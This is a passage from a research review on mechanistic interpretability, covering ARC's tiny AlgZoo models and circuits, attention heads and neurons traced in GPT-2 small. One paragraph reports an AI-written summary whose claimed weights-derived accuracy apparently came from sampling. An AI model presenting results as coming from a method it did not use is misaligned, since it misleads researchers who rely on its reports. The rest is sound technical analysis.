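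Neurons 1, 6 and 7 build on this pair. Neuron 7 holds the running maximum minus the latest number. Neuron 6 holds the same difference but leaves the second-latest number out of the maximum, and neuron 1 leaves out the third-latest. Leave-one-out maximums are useful for this task because they can identify the second-largest number. For the sequence 3, 9, 5, leaving out each number in turn gives maximums of 9, 5 and 9, and the one that differs, 5, is the second-largest number.

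ARC extended the idea by hand-building a 22-neuron network that computes all ten leave-one-out maximums and is right 99% of the time, but could not match most of the trained model's neurons to those in the hand-built one. Most of the other 11 neurons in the trained model are more densely connected. ARC's descriptions of the first five are also approximate, and the errors matter more as the neurons get more complex. So ARC has a more accurate method than the trained model's, but cannot calculate from the weights why the model is right 95.3% of the time rather than, say, 80%.

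### Attempts by others

In a LessWrong comment on *AlgZoo*, a reader took up the challenge and studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8. The activity of these neurons closely follows a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest arrived. The formula explains about 99% of the variance, though nearer 95% for some subsets. The commenter called this "far from a complete explanation by your standards", because it left most of the network unexamined and only partly showed how the network's weights produce the pattern.

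Another commenter, Martin Keane, found that ablating almost any neuron badly hurts accuracy, so the unexplained neurons matter too. Keane described the network's state as moving along a spiral, with the angle recording a number's position in the sequence. A smaller correction distinguishes cases where the largest number comes first from those where the second-largest does. When asked to turn this into a mechanistic estimate, Keane posted code that breaks the computation into linear steps, but was unsure whether it qualified.

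When Paul Christiano returned to run ARC later in 2026, he wrote in the comments on his announcement, *Returning to ARC* (2026), that explaining the AlgZoo models would still be "a huge milestone". A commenter replied that they had already solved the 432-parameter one with a tool whose code is private. The summary they posted, written by Anthropic's model Fable, attributes the AlgZoo model's errors to numbers that are adjacent in rank and too close for it to separate. It gives an accuracy of 0.953019 read from the weights, identical to the figure from sampling. But even a million random runs would typically give a figure that is off by about 0.0002, so one deduced separately from the weights should differ slightly. Most likely, both figures came from the same sampled inputs. If so, the summary describes where the model fails but doesn't provide the estimate ARC asked for.

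### Is the standard too strict?

*ARC's research agenda*, an outside critique, notes that ARC requires an estimate to be accurate and to take no more compute than sampling. That is more than people usually mean by understanding. A programmer can know exactly how a sorting program with a rare bug works and still find that running the program takes less compute than any other way of learning how often the bug occurs.

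In another respect the standard is looser than complete reverse engineering, because nobody has to be able to read the explanation. Christiano expects that an explanation of a chess program would predict how often it wins but could not be used to teach a person the rules of chess. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not interpretability.

The 432-parameter model has not been completely explained even by a less strict standard. Neither ARC nor the commenters have published a program that a person could follow and that could replace all 16 neurons. Nanda and colleagues achieved roughly that for modular addition in a network 500 times larger. Parameter count is evidently a poor guide to difficulty at this scale. Modular addition has a compact mathematical description that the larger network repeats across hundreds of neurons, whereas the smaller network does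 its work with fewer neurons than ARC's own readable design needed.

*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), estimates the average output of networks with about 330,000 random weights, sometimes with less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling needs for the same error. The method relies on the weights being random, and ARC has yet to extend it to trained networks in general. This too suggests that training adds the structure that makes a network hard to explain, so the third premise of the yardstick argument would have to use a measure of that structure rather than a parameter count.

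ARC considers full understanding of its tiny models practically a prerequisite for full understanding of language models, which can easily do the same tasks. The tiny models are a reasonable test of methods, but a weaker basis for predicting how hard language models will be to explain. A language model has many more neurons, so it might do such a task in a more understandable way than a network with only 16. ARC plans to use gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks, to search for the explanations. Christiano thinks there is a less than 50% chance that finding an explanation this way is not much harder than training the network.

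## Behaviours traced to circuits in GPT-2 small

Most detailed explanations of GPT-2 small cover a single behaviour. A researcher chooses a kind of sentence that the model completes reliably, finds the parts of the model that matter for it, and works out what each part contributes. The best-known result is the circuit that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification.

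### Mary and John, head by head

A short rule gives the right answer: list the names so far, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that together carry out this rule. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with both numbered from zero.

| Role | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" |
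| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies |

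Wang and colleagues put the total at 28 in abstracts on two conference websites, but the paper itself names only these 26.

First, at "went", the previous-token heads record that the word before it was "John". At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. The induction heads also mark that position, but they do so by attending to "went", the token whose predecessor was "John". Induction heads normally help to predict that a word will be followed by the same word as last time, which here would be "went", but later heads in this circuit use their output as a pointer to the first "John".

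At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads (S for subject, which is John) read this information from the second "John". They change the name movers' queries so that these heads attend less to "John". The name movers then give "Mary" 59% of their attention on average, and copy whatever they attend to. To check this, Wang and colleagues passed names through the OV part of each name mover in isolation. The input name was among the five top-scoring output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

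The S-inhibition heads pass on which name is repeated and where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated these two signals by patching in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. The gap between the logits for "Mary" and "John" is normally about 3.55. It fell to 1.77 when they reversed the information about the name, to −0.99 when they reversed the position, and to −3.16 when they reversed both. The position evidently matters more. It seems to be relative, because adding words to the start of the sentence left the gap unchanged.

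Two groups of heads do not fit the simple rule. The negative name movers also attend to "Mary", but they lower its score. Wang and colleagues speculated that this hedges against confident mistakes, which sharply increase the loss. Later work describes the behaviour as copy suppression. The backup name movers normally contribute little. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the gap fell by only 5% because the backups took over the copying. They suggested that this behaviour came from training with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Researchers now call the effect self-repair.

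Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output with a technique they called path patching. It changes a head's output for only one chosen receiver, whereas ordinary activation patching changes it for everything downstream. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, then replaced what one head sent to the receiver with its value from the second run, while the other heads kept their original outputs. This identified the name movers when the receiver was the final scores, and the S-inhibition heads when the receiver was the name movers. They continued in this way back to the previous-token heads.

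### What the 26 heads leave out

The circuit scored 87% for faithfulness and failed the hardest completeness test in experiments that ablate only attention heads. Its 26 heads have about 5.1 million parameters, or 4% of the model, but the MLPs, which have 57 million, all keep running during these experiments.

Ablating any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but ablating all of them together changed the gap to −1.1, so the model preferred "John". Ablating the first layer's MLP alone was about as damaging. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs' role for future work. They also did not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", or how the induction heads' output comes to act as a pointer.

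Even so, the account led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues inserted a remark such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the remark mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence did not cause the errors on its own. Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit. When "Mary" is repeated, the S-inhibition heads also attend to its second occurrence, which the published account does not cover.

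### Greater-than, where MLPs do the work

Attention heads are well suited to moving a name from one place to another, but comparing two numbers requires some computation at a single position, and the MLPs perform most of that computation. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 small sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The tokeniser splits such years into two-digit halves, so a sensible next token is any number from 33 to 99. They scored the model by its total probability on valid years minus its total on invalid ones, and GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% over 10,000 sentences.

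The circuit has seven attention heads and the MLPs of the last four layers, numbered 8 to 11. The heads attend to "32" and copy it to the end of the sentence. MLPs 9 and 10 then raise the scores of the years above 32. MLP 11 raises roughly the next 50 years, which also limits the length of the predicted war. MLP 8 works mostly through the later MLPs. Cutting its direct link to the output lowered the score by 14%, while cutting its links to the other three MLPs lowered it by 39%.

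To test the circuit, Hanna and colleagues gave most of the model a version of the sentence with a start year ending in 01, and let the real year reach the output only through the circuit's connections. The score was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's. When they swapped the two inputs, so that the circuit received the 01 year and the rest of the model received the real one, the score was −36.6%.

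Most of the 3,072 neurons in MLP 10 had almost no effect on the task. No single neuron could do the comparison, because a neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled up or down, while the cutoff between valid and invalid years has to move with the start year. But the ten most important neurons, added together, produced a rough version of the right pattern.

Hanna and colleagues could not say how the MLPs work out which numbers come after the start year. The attention heads' outputs arrange the years in order, which an MLP could seemingly use to compare them. However, removing the dimensions that contain this ordering changed the model's performance very little. Erasing all the information about the year that a linear formula could read from the heads' outputs only lowered the score from 81.7% to 64.7%. The MLPs might simply have memorised which numbers come after each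 start year. Later work revisited the question with transcoders.

The circuit's behaviour on other prompts suggests something between a lookup table and a general understanding of numbers. It recovers 98.8% of performance on sentences about events that "started" in one year and "ended" in another, and 88.9% on price ranges. On a list of rising years it recovers only 67.8%, but adding MLP 7 and two more heads raises this to 90.3%. The circuit is also active when it should not be. When given the year an event ended and prompted for the year it started, GPT-2 small predicts a later year. For "17YY is smaller than 17", where YY stands for any two digits, the greater-than circuit would give a correct answer, but the model uses other parts and repeats YY.

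### Acronyms, weekdays, verbs and pronouns

García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, studied how the model turns a phrase such as "The Chief Executive Officer" into "CEO". They used 800 phrases of random nouns, so that the model could not have memorised the acronyms. Eight heads are enough for the task, and with every other head ablated, the circuit did slightly better than the full model. Four of the eight, called "letter movers", attend from the last letter written to the capital letter of the next word and copy it. The other four pass along information about the preceding word, which helps the letter movers locate the next one. Unlike in the greater-than task, patching the MLPs made no relevant difference.

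*Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small*, by Gould, Ho and colleagues, attributes the model's completion of "If today is Monday, tomorrow is" mostly to two attention heads. Head 9.1 is the only one whose output always ranks the right day above the other six, though its top tokens also include irrelevant words. Head 10.3 mostly copies "Monday", which may help by raising the scores of days over those of other words. MLP 9, which runs between the two heads, lowers the score of the day named in the prompt. The paper reports that the findings extend to months and numbers, but there are only seven weekday prompts to test. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) compares the circuits for continuing numerals, number words and months to see which parts they share.

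*Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) traces how the model handles subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "walks" after "Alice" but "walk" after "Alice and Bob". It finds that a small fraction of the network nearly matches the full model on the basic task, but that more complex sentences require substantially more of the network.

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, found directions in GPT-2 small's weights that push the output towards "he" or "she", by an amount that depends on the context. Scaling the model's output along these directions changes the pronoun it predicts. Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) compared three methods of finding the parts of the model responsible for gender bias, aiming to reduce that bias without harming the model's general abilities.

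Many of these behaviours use the same heads. The indirect-object, greater-than, acronym and weekday circuits (counting five heads for weekdays) have 46 heads in total, but only 35 are distinct. Five of the eight acronym heads also belong to the indirect-object circuit. Head 9.9, for instance, moves names in the indirect-object task and letters in the acronym task. This overlap could make the whole model easier to explain, because a new circuit may consist largely of familiar heads. But it also means that a head's role in one task doesn't fully describe what the head does. Ahmad and colleagues found that even within the indirect-object task, a name mover combines several overlapping functions along separate directions in its weights.

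### How well the circuits have held up

Which parts of the model appear sufficient for a behaviour depends on what replaces the rest. Gould and colleagues found that five heads could predict the next weekday when the other heads were set to their average output over sentences that still mentioned "today" and "tomorrow". When the averages came from sentences with random words instead of "today" and "tomorrow", the five heads did poorly, and the researchers had to add a sixth, head 6.9, which copies the named day.

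In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues asked whether faithfulness scores can even identify the better of two circuits. They made many variants of published circuits by swapping some parts for others while keeping the size the same. They then measured each variant's faithfulness and, separately, how well it reproduced the model's behaviour on new prompts. The table gives the share of pairs in which the variant with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts.

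| What replaces the rest of the model | Indirect object | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|
| Values from another prompt | 6.1% | 4.4% |
| Average values | 24.7% | 6.2% |
| Zero | 19.5% | 53.4% |

With zeros as the replacement values on the greater-than task, the score did no better than chance. Part of the increase down the columns comes from the study's design, because the test on new prompts always used values from other prompts and so naturally agrees best with scores obtained the same way. The design cannot explain the errors in the first row. It also cannot explain why, among circuits found by four automated search methods, scores based on values from other prompts ranked the worse circuit higher in 13% to 24% of pairs. Geng and colleagues attribute many of these errors to the replacements, which alter the inputs to parts inside the circuit so that those parts no longer compute what they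 would in the intact model. Restoring some of the original signals corrected 96 of 100 selected errors. A better search method would not remove the problem, because the score would still sometimes rank the worse circuit higher. The published indirect-object circuit did well in this study, giving the same answer as the model on 99% of new prompts.

Averaging over many sentences can also hide differences between them. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt from a single run of the model, without replacing anything with averages. For each head that matters, they find the inputs that made it attend where it did by removing them one at a time, most influential first, until the attention falls below a threshold. They then repeat the process for the parts that produced those inputs. In GPT-2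 small, the circuits averaged about 85 parts and 154 connections for indirect-object prompts, 45 and 81 for greater-than prompts, and 27 and 28 for pronoun prompts. These totals include MLPs and embeddings, so they are not directly comparable with the count of 26 heads.

The indirect-object circuits fell into distinct groups, mainly according to the order of the names. The model identifies the right name differently in "When Mary and John went" than in "When John and Mary went", and the heads receive different information. Wang and colleagues had used both orders, so their circuit combines at least two mechanisms. Franco and colleagues also had a language model describe 13,406 of the connections in GPT-2 small. For 63% of them, the description fitted the texts where the connection was strongest better than it fitted random texts. A description can pass this test and still be vague or partly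 wrong.

### The same task in six models

In November 2026, He and colleagues compared networks to test whether a circuit found in one model also describes another. They used pairs of prompts that differ only in which name is repeated, so that the right answer is "Mary" for one and "John" for the other. They ran the model on the first prompt but, at the last token only, replaced the outputs of a chosen set of heads with those heads' outputs on the second prompt. If the model switched to the second prompt's answer, those heads must carry the information that decides between the names.

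In GPT-2 small, three S-inhibition heads from the circuit of Wang and colleagues (7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) were enough to switch the answer in 90.5% of cases. The best pair switched it in only 47%. This supports the older account, in which the S-inhibition heads determine which name the name movers avoid. It does not mean that three heads can do the whole task, because the rest of the model was running normally and the name movers, for example, still had to copy the name.

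The other five models came from Stanford's Mistral project, which trained them with one recipe and different random seeds. All six are between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate on the task. In each of the five, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads could switch the answer at least 90% of the time. One head of the pair was always in layer 8 and the other in layer 9 or 10, whereas the three in GPT-2 small are in layers 7 and 8. The training recipe may explain some of the difference from GPT-2 small, but the five also differ among themselves. At a stricter threshold of 95%, three of them need two heads and two need three. One model went from needing two heads to needing three and back during the second half of its training, while its accuracy hardly changed.

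The exact head counts deserve little weight, since GPT-2 small barely passes the 90% threshold with three heads and needs four at a 95% threshold. Still, models with the same architecture and nearly the same accuracy can divide the same task differently. A circuit's general plan may carry over from one model to another, but researchers have to identify its components again in each model.

### How much ordinary text the circuits cover

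None of these studies reports what share of ordinary text its circuit explains. The researchers tested the circuits on prompts written for the purpose: 15 sentence templates for the indirect object (each with the names in either order), one for the main greater-than experiments, and seven sentences for the weekdays. The four circuits above contain 35 heads, about a quarter of those in GPT-2 small, but that fraction doesn't show how much text they explain, because each circuit describes only what its heads do on one kind of prompt. For example, most of the name movers, including the negative and backup ones, also affect the model's predictions on repeated strings of random tokens, which have no names to move.

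The share is probably very small. GPT-2 small makes 14 predictions while reading "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", one after each token, and the circuit explains only part of the last one. The circuit is scored by comparing the model's output for "Mary" with its output for "John", so anything that raises both equally cancels out. The 26 heads were never meant to explain why the model expects a name after "gave a drink to" rather than "the" or "his".

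## Attention heads and neurons examined one by one

A circuit shows what a head or neuron does on one kind of sentence. Other researchers have started from a single head or neuron and studied what it does across ordinary text. If most had one function each, a list of the 144 heads and 36,864 neurons, with their functions and connections, would explain much of GPT-2 small.

### A survey of all 144 heads

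Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, covered every head in the model. They trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer on the outputs of its 12 heads, laid end to end. Each head supplies 64 numbers, so the combined vector has 768, and so does each feature direction that the autoencoder learns. Cutting a direction back into 12 slices shows which heads produce the feature. The share belonging to head k is the length of its slice divided by the total length of all 12:

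share of head k in feature i = |dᵢₖ| / (|dᵢ₁| + … + |dᵢ₁₂|)

For each head, Robert Krzyzanowski examined the ten features with the largest shares and the texts on which they were most active, then judged whether the ten features had anything in common.

| Verdict on the ten features | Heads | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| All related | 14 | 9.7% |
| All related, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 5.6% |
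| Two clear groups | 4 | 2.8% |
| Several unrelated groups | 118 | 81.9% |

Kissane and colleagues conclude that about 90% of the heads do at least two jobs, including eight heads that do a single job with minor exceptions. The 14 heads that may do only one job include head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, and head 8.1, which copies prepositions. Heads in the first four layers mostly deal with single tokens and pairs of tokens. The middle layers have features for more abstract things, such as phrases that give a reason, and the last layer mostly makes grammatical adjustments.

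To check that the features reflected what the heads actually do, the researchers tested head 10.2 without using the autoencoder. From its features, the head appeared to copy digits, as in "Image 2/8" followed later by "Image 5/8", and to predict the random-looking characters at the end of a web address. The researchers wrote prompts for each task and ablated the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Ablating head 10.2 had the largest effect on both tasks.

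The verdicts are rough. Each rests on only ten features, and the ranking favours a head's most prominent job, so a head whose features all match may still have other jobs. The verdict also depends on how broadly a job is defined. All ten features of head 5.10 track the topic of the text, but some of the topics are unrelated, so Krzyzanowski counted the head as having several jobs. Counting "keeps track of the topic" as one job would move it to the other end of the table. The survey also omits features that several heads produce together, and it describes what a head adds to the residual stream but not how its QK part selects the tokens it attends to.

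The autoencoders also miss part of what the heads do. When Kissane and colleagues replaced a layer's attention output with an autoencoder's reconstruction, they recovered 76% to 99% of the loss, depending on the layer, relative to setting the output to zero. They could interpret about 80% of the features in a sample of 30 per layer.

Even so, the features helped with a question that work on the indirect-object circuit had left open. The S-inhibition heads receive a signal about where the repeated name first appeared, but Wang and colleagues could not tell exactly what the signal was. Three features in layer 5 mattered most, and all three depend on whether the name came before or after the word "and" in "Mary and John". Kissane and colleagues then changed the names and added filler words in two places, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". When they patched the outputs of layers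 5 and 6 from these altered prompts into the original, 93% of the gap between the two names' logits remained. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", 44% remained. Five other replacements for "and" left between 29% and 68%, so the word matters, but some of the signal remains without it.

### Copy suppression in head 10.7

Head 10.7's behavior on ordinary text has been explained more fully than that of any other head in GPT-2 small. It is one of the negative name movers, the heads that lower the score of the right answer in the Mary and John sentences. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that, in all kinds of text, the head similarly lowers the score of words that the model is about to repeat.

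One example is the phrase "All's fair in love and". Because "love" is already in the text, earlier layers make it a likely next token. At "and", the QK part of head 10.7 matches this prediction to the earlier "love", so the head attends to that token. Its OV part then lowers the score of "love", which leaves more probability for "war". The head improves the model's predictions because earlier layers copy earlier tokens too readily.

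McDougall and colleagues first tested the account on the head's weights. They calculated how the OV part changes token scores when the head attends to each token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose scores fell most. Many of the exceptions were words such as "of" and "the", which are not a reason to expect the same word again soon. For the QK part, they calculated which token in the vocabulary would attract the most attention if the model were predicting a particular token. For 95.7% of tokens, it was the predicted token itself.

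On real text, the 5% of predictions that the head improved most account for half of its total benefit. The researchers sampled these predictions and found that 80% met their definition of copy suppression. In many of the other texts they examined, the head suppressed a word closely related to the earlier one, such as "prison" after "prisons".

To measure how much of the head this explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything from its output that the account does not mention. They kept what the head copies from an earlier token only if that token was among the 5% that the model, at that point, considered most likely to come next. From what remained, they kept only the part that lowers the earlier token's own score. The measure is

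effect explained = 1 − D(restricted head) / D(ablated head)

where D is the average KL divergence from the intact model's predictions. KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. The ablated head always gives its average output. The restricted head explained 76.9% of the effect, but other tests of the same account gave very different figures.

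| What the researchers kept | Measure | Effect explained |
|---|---|---|
| Only attention to strongly predicted tokens | KL divergence | 95.2% |
| Only the lowering of each token's own score | KL divergence | 81.1% |
| Both restrictions together | KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Both restrictions together | Average change in loss | 82% |
| Both restrictions together | Size of the change in loss at each token | 45% |
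| Attention recalculated from the predicted token alone | KL divergence | 25% |
| The same, with related words and fitted corrections | KL divergence | 61% |

The average change in loss gives an inflated figure of 82% because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Head 10.7 worsens the model's predictions almost as often as it improves them, so the cancellation is large. Measuring the size of the change at each token prevents this and lowers the figure to 45%.

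The largest drop is in the test of the head's attention. The 95.2% test limits which tokens the head can attend to but keeps its real attention weights for those tokens. It therefore shows that the account identifies the right tokens, but not that it predicts how strongly the head attends to them. In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention using only the direction in the residual stream that represents the predicted token. This explained 25% of the effect, even though they left the head's OV part unrestricted.

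They raised the figure to 61% by including related words, such as plurals and capitalised forms, and by fitting two correction numbers for every token in the vocabulary. This account uses about 100,000 fitted numbers to describe a head with 197,000 parameters. Neel Nanda, who supervised the work, put the stricter result at 30–40% in the 2023 debate recorded by Greenblatt and colleagues, but the paper gives 25%.

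The head may have no other job despite the shortfall. The improved version of the stricter test went badly wrong on 57 of 6,000 predictions, and in 39 of those the head was attending mostly to a capitalised word. McDougall and colleagues take this as a sign that the test misses some cases of copy suppression, probably involving names. In the debate, Nanda added that the team had found no examples in which the head mattered for any other reason. But the 76.9% test is fairly lenient. The same restrictions preserved more than half of many other heads' effects in the last three layers, though head 10.7 scored highest.

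The account also helps explain self-repair, in which other heads compensate for the loss of the name movers in the Mary and John sentences. Once the name movers stop promoting "Mary", head 10.7 and its counterpart 11.10 have less to suppress, so they lower the score of "Mary" by less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the repair to this. Much of the rest comes from the backup heads. The name movers' output normally steers these heads away from "Mary", and without it they attend to the name and copy it. The direction for the predicted token explains only part of this steering, so the signal that triggers the backup heads is still partly unknown.

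### What induction heads leave unexplained

Induction heads are the best-known kind of attention head, and researchers have found them in models of many sizes. When a token repeats, they predict that whatever followed it last time will follow it again. This rule is simple enough to write in a few lines of code, so it is a good test of how much of a head's behavior a plausible label explains.

In the 2023 debate, one of the sceptics denied that induction heads exist, in the sense of heads that this rule explains well. Nanda asked what would happen if someone replaced such a head with code that does strict induction. The sceptics estimated that the code would recover 10–20% of the loss caused by replacing the head with its average output, and one of them said that this fitted Redwood Research's causal scrubbing results. The estimate is a rough figure for induction heads in general, not a measurement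 on GPT-2 small, and the participants expected the answer to vary from model to model.

Greenblatt and colleagues also discussed why the rule might recover so little. Nobody had shown that these heads do only induction. The original evidence came from multiplying out the weights of small models and finding that one of the resulting terms performs induction, which leaves the other terms unexplained. Later evidence came from repeated strings of random tokens, on which a head has little to do except induction. Nanda listed several variants that strict induction would miss, such as heads that need several tokens to match and heads that have to choose between continuations when a word has been followed by different things.

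Head 5.1 in GPT-2 small is a clear example of an induction head that responds more strongly when more than one token matches. Kissane and colleagues compared it with head 5.5, another induction head in the same layer, starting from the features of each. On repeated random tokens, head 5.5 put about 70% of its attention on the token that induction would select, even when only one token matched. Head 5.1 put less than 30% there after a one-token match, but more than 70% once two or more tokens matched. The researchers then changed a token in longer repeats from real text so that only the last token still matched. Head 5.1's attention to the expected token fell from 55% to 5%, while head 5.5 still gave it 43%.

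A program for strict induction would be badly wrong for head 5.1, because it would predict strong attention after every one-token match. Adding a condition on match length would fix that error, but the program would still have to specify how strongly the head attends in each case and what else it does.

### Python programs in place of attention

Writing such programs by hand for 144 heads would be slow. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (June 2026), Hayes, Li and Andreas had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 write them. They recorded where each head attends on sentences from TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and put a summary of the strongest links between tokens into a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. Claude then wrote a Python function that takes a sentence and returns a full table of attention weights. The function could call standard software for parsing grammar.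 Claude revised each program once after seeing the sentences where the program did best and worst, and the researchers kept the better version.

They did this for GPT-2 small and three other models, and ended up with 1,664 programs, one for each head. The whole library cost about $150. To score a program, they compared its attention weights Â with the head's real weights A:

overlap = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â)

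The sums run over every pair of tokens. Suppose that at some token a head gives 80% of its attention to the first token and 20% to the previous one, while the program predicts 60% and 40%. The smaller values in each pair of percentages add up to 0.8 and the larger ones to 1.2, so the overlap is 0.8/1.2, or 67%.

The best program for each head in GPT-2 small had an average overlap of 69% according to the paper's main text, but 61% according to a table in its appendix. This means that the programs put roughly 82% or 76% of the attention in the right places. For 95.8% of the heads, the best program was one that Claude had written for a different head. The programs written for the heads themselves had an average overlap of only 46%. The library evidently contains some patterns that fit many heads tolerably well.

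The most common pattern is to attend to the first token. Attention weights must add up to one, so a head has to attend somewhere even when it has nothing to contribute. Many heads then attend to the first token, from which they copy very little. A program that always selects the first token can score well on such a head but miss the few places where the head contributes something. Hayes and colleagues note that their broad categories may hide differences of this kind.

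They next replaced heads in the running models with the programs, starting with the heads that had the highest overlap. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity rose by as little as 16%, averaged over GPT-2 small and two larger models. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss rose by about 0.15. Programs from the wrong category raised perplexity by more than 1,000% before a tenth of the heads had been replaced. In GPT-2 small, the right programs also did less damage than deleting the same heads, at every level tested.

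This is good evidence that the programs capture something real about where the heads attend, but it covers less of the model than "a quarter of the heads" suggests. A program replaces only the QK part of a head and leaves the OV part, which determines what the head copies, unchanged and unexplained. The QK parts of 36 heads contain about 3.5 million parameters, or less than 3% of GPT-2 small. The researchers also measured perplexity on TinyStories, the same simple text they had used to write the programs. Finally, deleting a head outright is a weaker baseline than replacing its output with the average output, or its attention with the average attention to each position.

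Hayes and colleagues tested the altered models on six sets of multiple-choice questions about science and everyday reasoning. Replacing 30–40% of the heads with programs did little harm, and they conclude that the method almost completely captures what those heads do. The results for GPT-2 small don't support such a strong conclusion. The model answered nearly as well with up to about half of its heads deleted as it did with programs in their place. Answering these questions evidently doesn't depend much on those heads, so good answers cannot show that the programs reproduce what the heads do.

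The researchers acknowledge that many of the high-scoring programs are not very complex, and that a substantial fraction of heads have an overlap below 60%. The study did not find a complete set of good programs for any model. Still, the method requires few resources, and anyone can read the programs and run them on new text. A later attempt with a more capable language model and more rounds of correction could show how much of the remaining gap comes from limited effort and how much from heads that no short program describes.

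### Neurons that recur in retrained models

GPT-2 small has 256 times as many neurons as heads, so choosing which neurons to study is itself difficult. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) reasoned that a neuron is more likely to have a clear meaning if it reappears each time the same kind of model is trained from scratch. They used five GPT-2 small models that other researchers had trained from different random starting points, not OpenAI's own weights.

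They ran the five models on 100 million tokens and, for each neuron in one model, found the most closely correlated neuron anywhere in each of the other four. They averaged those four correlations. Some correlation is inevitable with so many candidates, so they subtracted the figure they got after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer together. They called a neuron universal if more than 0.5 remained, a threshold they admit is arbitrary.

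By this test, 4.16% of the neurons in the first copy (about 1,530) were universal, compared with 1.23% in a copy of GPT-2 medium. Universal neurons are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as one would expect if each detects one thing.

Gurnee and colleagues sorted the universal neurons into families, mainly in GPT-2 medium. They wrote several hundred automatic tests, each measuring how much of the variation in a neuron's activity is explained by a simple property of the text. The most common kind responds to one particular word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters, some neurons respond to the letter itself and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. Other neurons respond to the previous token, to the position in the text, to grammatical properties such as negation, or to subjects such as medicine.

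These families describe when neurons are active. To learn what the neurons do, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied each neuron's output weights by the token table. The result shows which tokens' scores the neuron raises or lowers. One neuron raises the scores of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are probably years. Another lowers the scores of tokens with an opening bracket. Neurons that raise the scores of a group of tokens become more common from the middle of the model onwards, and at the very end there are many more neurons that lower such scores. These suppressing neurons tend to be active when a token from their group does come next, so they may temper predictions that are plausible but uncertain.

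Some neurons act through attention heads. In GPT-2 medium, one neuron in effect switches off a head in the next layer. Deleting the neuron's contribution to the head's input made the head attend less to the first token and increased the head's output.

The study does not count how many neurons have an explanation of both when they activate and what they do. It also found many near-duplicate neurons, which may respond differently to rarer inputs, so a label based on common inputs could be incomplete. *Universal neurons* may differ in importance from the rest. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up on five retrained models, reports that more than 80% of them remain universal from one stage of training to the next and that ablating them significantly raises the loss. The ablation result shows that these neurons matter, but it does not test whether their descriptions are correct.

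### Neurons that adjust confidence

The best-tested neurons in OpenAI's GPT-2 small are six in the last layer. They puzzled researchers because they have large output weights but hardly change any token's score directly. Training penalises large weights, so these ought to be useful for something. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out how these entropy neurons function. (Entropy is a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens.)

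Stolfo and colleagues found that about a dozen directions in the residual stream have almost no direct effect on the model's final comparison with the token table. The entropy neurons write almost entirely in those directions, so they make the final vector longer without favouring any token. The last layer norm then rescales the vector to a standard size before the comparison. When the part in those directions grows, the rest shrinks, and the tokens' scores move closer together.

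For example, if only two tokens were possible, with scores of 4 and 2, the model would give the first a probability of 88%. Halving both scores would reduce that to 73%, so the first token would still be more likely, but the model would be less confident in it.

To test this explanation, the researchers fixed each neuron at its average value and measured the change in loss over 25,600 tokens, then repeated the experiment with the layer norm's scaling held fixed. Holding the scaling fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it removed a substantial part of the effect for the six entropy neurons, and in some cases most of it, as the explanation predicts.

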